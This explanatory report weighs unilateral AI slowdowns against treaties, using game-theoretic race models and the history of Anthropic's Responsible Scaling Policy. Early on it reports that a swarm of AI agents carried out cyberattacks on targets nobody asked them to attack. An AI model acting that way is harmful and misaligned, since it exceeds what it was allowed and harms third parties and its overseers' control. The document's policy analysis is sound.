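# Restraining powerful AI: which measures one party can take alone and which need a treaty

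## Restraint, promises, agreements and treaties: the basic terms

A restraint mechanism is a rule or practice that limits how people develop, release or use artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include waiting periods before a company deploys a new model, compulsory safety tests and limits on the size of training runs. Campaigners have called for a pause or a slowdown since at least 2023. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for one too.

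In September of that year, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This left open who should slow down first. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading companies had signed a statement on this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

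A laboratory that has just finished training a model and wants two more months to study it has three options. It can take the two months and accept that a rival may use them to pull ahead. It can offer to wait if named rivals wait too. Or it can carry on at full speed while it asks governments for a binding rule that covers everybody, at home and abroad. Anthropic has both acted alone and argued for a law. As Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, in November it adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones, while proposing 60 to 90 days for a law that would also cover its competitors. The difference between the two waits is at least a hint of how much a company thinks it can give up by itself.

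Governments face the same choice with more at stake. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a "lead" in AI is not one quantity, since the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China runs AI in more of its factories and hospitals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on this view an international agreement is probably necessary. Whether one country can act alone therefore depends on how long the slowdown has to last, and its advocates disagree about that by years.

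### Models, chips and self-improvement

An AI model is a program that developers train instead of writing line by line. They show it enormous amounts of text, images or tasks and adjust its many billions of internal numbers until its output is good enough. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level rises quickly. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI developers.

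Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the seconds the training lasts, and the share of that capacity the developer actually uses. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at a 40% share, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, though only loosely, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Compute is still useful for setting limits because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test.

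The need for compute is also why advanced chips matter so much in this debate. Anthropic maintains that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little compute. It says they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls, which restrict the chips companies may sell abroad. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with those laboratories and supports the controls. But chips are physical goods, so a government can stop them at the border more easily than it can stop an idea.

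Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. A company trains a model that is good at programming and running experiments, then sets many copies of it to work on the next model. The next model is better at the same job, so the one after that arrives sooner or improves by more. Amodei writes that this process has made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, at Anthropic and across the industry. Much of this work happens inside a company before there is a product to sell, so a rule that applies only when a product reaches the public would not cover it.

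Two kinds of restraint target this loop directly. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all development of frontier models. A speed limit slows progress without stopping it, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very mild example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants speed limits in law but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens Anthropic's offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90. If nobody knows where the edge is, the driver has to stop. The main disagreement is whether developers can learn to make each new model safe while they are building the next. Amodei thinks that even a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risk, because today's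 models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

### Five forms of commitment

Promises of restraint differ in how firmly they bind the party that makes them, which is separate from how much that party gives up. A company can promise on its own to stop all training for a year, and a hundred states can sign a treaty that requires almost nothing of them.

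The weakest form is the unilateral commitment, a promise by one company or country that does not depend on what others do. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like the access employees have. Because nobody else had to agree to this, Anthropic can also withdraw the promise without anyone's agreement.

A conditional commitment is a promise to show restraint if named others do so too. The party making it gives up little while the others refuse, and the offer gives them a reason to accept. Telling whether the condition holds requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its commitments. Lifland would have the United States begin with a unilateral pause, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would then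 become conditional. American development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and it would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Reciprocal unilateral measures are matching steps that countries announce separately, without a joint binding text. The United States might impose a waiting period on American companies, and China might announce the same for Chinese ones a week later. Each could drop its rule once the other did, so the arrangement would last mainly because neither side wanted to lose the other's restraint. Companies can also match each other's steps. ABC News reported that Altman called Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit.

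A political agreement is a joint undertaking between governments that is not legally binding. Much of the diplomacy on AI so far has taken this form. The non-binding texts listed in Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* include the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul and the recommendations of the OECD and UNESCO. The paper cites critics who find some of these initiatives too weak or object that they leave out too many countries. A government that breaks a political agreement may lose trust and find the next negotiation harder, but no other government has a legal claim against it.

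The strongest form is the treaty, a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, whatever its title.

### What counts as a treaty

The standard definition of a treaty comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international ...", whether it consists of one document or several related ones. An agreement's status depends on whether it meets this definition, not on whether it is called a treaty, a protocol, a pact or an exchange of letters.

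Each condition excludes some agreements. The agreement must be between states, so a contract between two AI companies is not a treaty, and neither is a deal between Anthropic and a foreign ministry. It must be in writing, so a spoken understanding between two presidents falls outside the definition, although Article 3 preserves any legal force the understanding may have on other grounds. It must also be governed by international law, so a joint declaration does not qualify if the governments behind it meant only to state an intention. This last condition separates treaties from political agreements, and it can be hard to apply because the two may look alike on paper. The wording usually shows which one a document is, since negotiators who want to avoid legal duties tend to write "should" or "intend to" where a treaty would have "shall".

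A treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith (Article 26). A state that has not joined is a non-party and has no duties under the treaty. Companies are not parties either. Suppose the United States and China agreed by treaty that no developer may use a new frontier model for AI research during the first 60 days after training. The treaty would bind the two governments, not companies such as OpenAI. Congress or a federal agency would normally have to write the waiting period into American law and assign someone to enforce it, and the Chinese authorities would have to do the same. A company that ignored the wait would then break national law. If either state never adopted the rule, it would break the treaty, and it could not use its own internal law as an excuse (Article 27).

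Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty applies to each party's whole territory (Article 29). If the drafters also want it to cover an American company's data centre in a country that has not joined, they have to say so in the text, and they may need that country's cooperation to make the provision work.

States can also agree on a treaty before they agree on its details. In a framework convention, they first accept broad obligations and later add specific ones in further agreements, usually called protocols. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas think this kind of treaty may be the most workable for AI, but they warn that many earlier framework conventions achieved little. They would combine a wide scope with firm duties where states already agree.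 The EU's 2024 AI Act is also binding, but it is legislation and applies directly to companies.

### Which agreements rivals might accept

Amodei set out his plan in three steps. First, a company opens itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Their governments help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

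He ranked three possible agreements with authoritarian governments by feasibility, in a list summarised by ABC News. The most feasible is a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or allowing users to make them. An agreement to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks or biological threats, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the hardest.

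The order roughly follows how much each government would have to give up. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have AI-made biological weapons, and a ban on them would leave the race between the two countries as it was. Shared testing would expose each side's newest products to foreigners, or at least to foreign standards. A speed limit would restrict the race itself. The easiest agreement to reach would therefore do nothing about self-improvement, the danger Amodei put first when he explained why he had come to favour a slowdown.

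Even the easy end of the ranking is disputed. On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had dismissed calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". A ban that is easy to sign may still be hard to verify, because a laboratory that helps to design a pathogen can look much like one that develops vaccines.

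Amodei argues that under the speed limit, a country moving "only somewhat fast" instead of "extremely fast" would lose little strategic advantage and might gain a great deal of safety. He compares the limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is weakest when one side starts ahead, because an equal limit on the pace of progress would tend to preserve its lead, whereas equal numbers of missiles leave the two sides level. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place, and they conclude that the United States will need a credible threat to get a mutual deal.

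### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

There is no reason to wait for negotiations before taking a measure that helps even if nobody else follows. Better computer security, for example, protects a company's models from theft whatever its rivals do. Slowing development gives the company time to study its models, but it may also let a less careful competitor take the lead.

Measures differ in whether outsiders can see them. Laws and published test results are public, but a waiting period inside a company's own data centre is not visible from outside, so rivals cannot tell whether to match it or make commitments that depend on it. This is the main reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

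A measure that requires access to another country's territory or firms needs that country's agreement. The United States can refuse to export a chip on its own, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in China unless China agrees. China is unlikely to agree before both sides have settled where the inspectors may go and what they may look at. Such measures therefore need a joint text of some kind, which may or may not have to be legally binding.

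A restraint may need to outlast a change of leadership. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and a new chief executive can rewrite a company's policy. That hardly matters for a 14-day wait, which ends before anyone leaves office. But a slowdown as long as the one Lifland has in mind would have to survive at least one American presidential election, and the Chinese government would want some reason to believe that it could.

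## Why one party's restraint can fail, and when it still pays

A country that slows its AI development alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while much of the added safety goes to others. Whether slowing down is still worthwhile depends mostly on how its rivals respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show which assumptions lead to which answer.

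### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. The illustrative scores below combine everything a government cares about, such as safety, wealth and power. If both countries hold back, each gets 8. If both race, each gets 3, because both run the risks and neither gains an advantage. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0. The score for racing alone determines what kind of game this is. The table gives A's scores, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

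| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8 | 0 |
| **A races** | 10 or 6 | 3 |

If racing alone is worth 10, A should race whatever B does. Racing gets A 10 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3, although both would prefer 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

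Now suppose racing alone scores only 6, because a reckless winner might cause a disaster that hits both countries. If a safe victory is worth 10 and a disaster −30, a 10% chance of disaster lowers the average score to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. (A disaster would lower some of the other scores too, but this example holds them fixed.) A now prefers to hold back if B does, since 8 is more than 6, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

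Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. A's average payoff is then 8p if it holds back and 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p, if it races. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 8p ≥ 3 + 3p, or p ≥ 0.6, so A needs to be at least 60% confident that B will hold back. At 50% confidence, racing is better, with an average payoff of 4.5 compared with 4 for holding back.

Writers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a more distant one. That assumption was easier to make before AI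 began to do much of the work of building its successors.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds the risk of disaster to the calculation. If the rival is holding back, building superintelligence alone makes sense only when the probability of disaster is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing is a reason to race only if the rival is already racing.

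### Penalties and repeated play

A penalty for cheating can change the prisoner's dilemma. When B complies, A gets 10 by cheating and 8 by complying. If B detects cheating with probability d and the penalty is F, A gets 10 − dF on average by cheating, so cheating has no advantage once dF reaches 2. A 50% chance of detection therefore requires a penalty of 4, and a 10% chance requires 20. If monitoring is weak, the penalty needed to deter cheating may be larger than anyone is willing to impose.

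An expected penalty of 2 is enough only if B complies. If B races and the same penalty applies to A, A still gets 3 − 2 = 1 from racing, compared with 0 from holding back. The expected penalty must be at least 3 for holding back to be at least as good as racing whatever B does.

Countries can also punish each other by withdrawing their own restraint. Suppose they face the same prisoner's dilemma every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A country that cheats gains 2 points this year but loses 5 in every later year, when it gets 3 instead of 8. If a point next year is worth δ points today (the discount factor), the later losses are worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. They at least match the gain when 5δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/7, so cheating doesn't benefit a government that values next year's points at least about 29% as much as this year's. Mutual racing is also stable,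 so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The threshold is low because the victim can always retaliate the next year. In a race with one decisive winner, the victim may not get that chance. Suppose that a year of cheating gives A a permanent victory with probability q, worth 10 in every later year. In each of those years, A gains 2 from having cheated if it won and loses 5 if it failed, so the minimum discount factor rises to 2/(7(1 − q)). At q = 50% it is 4/7. Once q reaches 5/7, or about 71%, no amount of patience is enough to keep A from cheating.

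Slow detection has a similar effect. If B takes two years to notice, A collects the extra 2 twice, and the minimum discount factor rises from 0.29 to about 0.53. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled a race between the United States and China and found that repeated play made matters worse, as did the arrival of "wonder weapons" and the option of a first strike. Adding risks that build up over time and threaten both sides could make cooperation possible in the model.

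### How much caution a lead can buy

Actual developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, not just whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and later researchers have extended the model. Each team has a level of capability and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

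When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level s equals its lead Δ divided by enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − e)s. It will not try to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. If enmity is 0.4 instead, the safety level is 0.5.

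Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In this model, that is exactly right when enmity between the rivals is at its maximum. When enmity is lower, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the runner-up would rather see a careful rival succeed than win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, which is an argument against more openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, traced much of this result to the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, luck also plays a part, and how much a lead matters depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the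 time when m is 50.

More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Two states that can see each other's capabilities might find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as an example of harmful secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The case illustrates the mechanism but does not test it, since the paper also describes an opposite case, in which American policymakers underrated Soviet progress towards a satellite until the launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed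 them to speed up their own programme.

### Voluntary promises with a price for breaking them

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied what happens if pairs of developers can make binding promises to each other. They simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful. Unsafe developers work faster and save the cost of precautions, but a disaster may wipe out their winnings. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, taking the risk is better for both the group and the individual if the chance of disaster is below 33%, and developers choose safety without any rule if it is above 78%. Between those two thresholds, the group would be better off with safety, but individual developers drift towards unsafe work.

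A promise in the model takes effect only if both developers accept it. A developer who accepts and then cheats loses speed, while one who refuses from the start faces no penalty. These promises increased safety in the middle range without suppressing risk-taking below 33%, whereas blanket punishment of unsafe work often suppressed it. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to make the promise, work safely with partners who had also promised, work unsafely with everyone else, and punish cheats. Some cheats survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat.

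The finding supports conditional promises, but it applies only partly to governments. In this model, a risk-taker that causes a disaster loses its winnings and everyone else is unharmed, which is the only reason a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. The penalty also works by slowing the cheat down, and few countries can slow down a rival power.

### Reasons to act first

A leader has a reason to slow down that a follower lacks, because the leader's system is the most capable and so sets the level of risk for everybody. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds its model around this idea. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is moderate,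 mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. When it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

In the worked example, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on a scale of disaster risk. At 0.9, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then races again, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The loss is small even though slowing down alone is the worse choice in the model at that level of risk. If the rival responds by slowing down too, the leader comes out ahead. The result assumes that the leader would itself suffer from the disaster, knows roughly how likely it is and has only one competitor.

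In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that a state that is well ahead and fears catastrophe enough does best to pause, even though its weaker rival races on. They assumed that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and that a pause removes the risk.

Some measures also benefit the country that takes them enough to be worth taking alone. In the illustrative game, A gains 2 by racing if B holds back and 3 if B races, so a precaution worth more than 3 to the country that takes it is worth taking whatever the other does. Better computer security is one example, and catching a faulty AI system before it damages the company's own network may be another. Small measures also carry less risk. The score of 0 for holding back alone is for a country that loses the race, and a two-week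 delay rarely sets a country back that far.

An early move can also change what the rival does. Suppose A holds back first and B can see this. If racing alone is worth 6 to B (an assurance game), B does better by holding back too, which is worth 8, so A's first step secures restraint on both sides without an agreement. If racing alone is worth 10 (a prisoner's dilemma), B races and A gets 0.

A country has to do more than promise restraint. One that secretly plans to race would make the same promise as an honest one, because its payoff is 6 instead of 3 if its rival holds back. Restraint is much harder to fake when it requires giving something up and outsiders can check it.

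At least some heads of AI companies describe their situation as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In its model, each firm can stop developing for good. If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions at once, neither goes past a certain level of risk, because a firm that stops at that point knows the other will notice and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

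In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of human participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised their own chance of a setback. The results did not confirm the preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk. The clearest pattern in the later analysis was that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. This fits the idea that restraint can spread, although the participants were not making decisions for a laboratory or a country.

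### Reasons to wait for others

The usual objection is that restraint hands the lead to whoever cares least about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Each additional rival makes it less likely that all of them will hold back. If country A needs three rivals to hold back, and each is 80% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all three will is only 51%, below the 60% that A needs. Still, most of those 72 programmes could not have overtaken the leaders during a delay of a few months, so only the rivals close enough to do so matter when a country considers such a delay.

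A firm may not stop even when it sees the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that expects a rival to reach AGI anyway would rather be first. Devices that commit firms to restraint can help in some of these cases.

A leader may also be too narrowly ahead to wait. It can use each week of its lead only once, so a two-week wait on each of four models a year could use up eight weeks of that lead. Roussel and colleagues found racing most likely when the two sides are nearly level, because a small shortcut can then decide the outcome.

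Letting a rival catch up may also change its behaviour. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a weaker state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that is right, a leader that slows down should stop slowing before its rival catches up. But keeping a large lead also has dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

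The leader can get around this problem by offering something other than time. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the weaker side gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, because each would lose by abandoning the deal. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

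### What would settle the argument

Whether one party's restraint works depends heavily on how likely each government thinks a disaster is, and their estimates may differ. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk. If the United States put the risk at 15% and China put it at 3%, the United States would hold back if China did, but China would race either way. An American pause would not lead China to pause, so its only benefit would be whatever safety it brought by itself. Evidence that convinced Chinese officials of the danger would do more than a longer American pause.

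It also matters whether a lead of a few months produces lasting dominance. Bauschard doubts it, because military and economic power also depend on factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers, which a better model does not provide on its own. If Bauschard is right, the race is not very decisive, a country can recover from having trusted the wrong rival, and the low threshold of 2/7 is more accurate. But if AI can quickly build better AI and turn it into weapons or industry, the first country to cheat may never face retaliation. The argument that falling behind would be fatal therefore also implies that informal restraint will not last.

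The longer a firm can cheat unnoticed, the larger the lead it gains. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that keep their newest models secret until release. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and the restrained firm keeps pace with it. A firm that cheats unnoticed for six months then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development. When the risk of disaster is in the middle range, mutual restraint breaks down if cheating takes too long to detect. Independent evaluators inside the companies would detect it sooner.

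How rivals will respond is the hardest thing to know in advance, but a country can test it with little risk. It can take a small, visible step, such as a two-week waiting period, and watch whether rivals match it, ignore it or speed up. If they match it, that would be evidence that the country is in an assurance game and can risk a longer wait. If they speed up, it has lost only two weeks.

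## What AI companies promise on their own

Several AI companies have taken steps that their rivals could copy, and Anthropic has the longest record of doing so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself in September 2023, originally included a duty to pause. Anthropic withdrew that duty in February 2026 but still delayed its training twice later that year.

### The 2023 pledge and its withdrawal

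The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that make up the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it had to stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. This commitment applied whether or not competitors made the same promise.

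Anthropic defined only the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, hoping that governments would help by the time it needed them. In May 2025 it put ASL-3 into effect. The main new safeguards were filters that scan users' prompts and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The cost turned out to be reasonable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, splits the company's requirements into those it plans to meet whatever others do and those it thinks every frontier developer would have to meet to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic recommends the second set of requirements to the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

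The lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong case that no team, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, including the developer's chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The case should also show that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work, search those records for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and publish what it finds. It could complete all these tasks without reaching the level of safety it recommends, because a foreign intelligence service might still be able to steal the model.

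The new policy also requires a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This requirement replaces the company's earlier duty to stop under certain conditions.

### The argument over the withdrawal

Anthropic (2026) admitted when it announced the change that its capability thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were harmless, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a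 threshold will struggle to persuade rivals to stop at that threshold.

Anthropic also had doubts about the highest levels of protection. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the missing levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It argued more broadly that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened when it withdrew the pledge.

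Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting, defended it in a personal post on LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might loosen its commitments if other developers did not match them. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to those commitments. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

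As Karnofsky says, Anthropic's policy always had an exception. But the 2024 text let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic fall short of its own recommendations without first identifying such a developer.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn pledge.

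Anthropic answers that it can do more good near the front of AI development. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The 2023 policy had some of this effect, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

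The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can push others to improve their practices without being in the lead, though less strongly. If so, slowing down would reduce Anthropic's influence but not eliminate it.

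Amodei still makes one unconditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for this, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would be enough.

### What Appendix A promises

Version 3.0 replaced the old duty with a short appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams.

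If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a company three months ahead might have to wait up to about three months.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a convincing case that the model is safe. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

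These commitments do not cover a very likely situation. If Anthropic and two rivals are within two months of each other, and one rival has weak or unknown safeguards, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its rivals are safe, so Appendix A does not require it to wait. Amodei describes the industry in similar terms, with American companies rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Outside evaluators at every company would make it much easier to find out.

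The company has since revised the policy several times. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that Appendix A does not cover, a statement of intent that leaves the decision to Anthropic. It also redefined the threshold for automated research, and refined the definition again in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling here means two years of progress in one, so if effective training scale (compute multiplied by efficiency gains) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

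Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models, not on its observations of current ones. Anthropic's assessment of its competitors now mainly determines whether Appendix A requires a delay.

Anthropic's board can approve further changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The company must publish changes by the day they take effect, and it issued five versions between February and July. Rivals and governments can follow every change but have no say in it.

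### Offers to slow down if others do

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, the company's centre for studying the effects of AI on society, said in a report that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did the same. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one. The joint pause would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries, stopping under the same conditions and with effective verification. Anthropic's stated expectation is weaker than a promise, and its condition is demanding, since it would fail if even one frontier laboratory refused or could not be checked.

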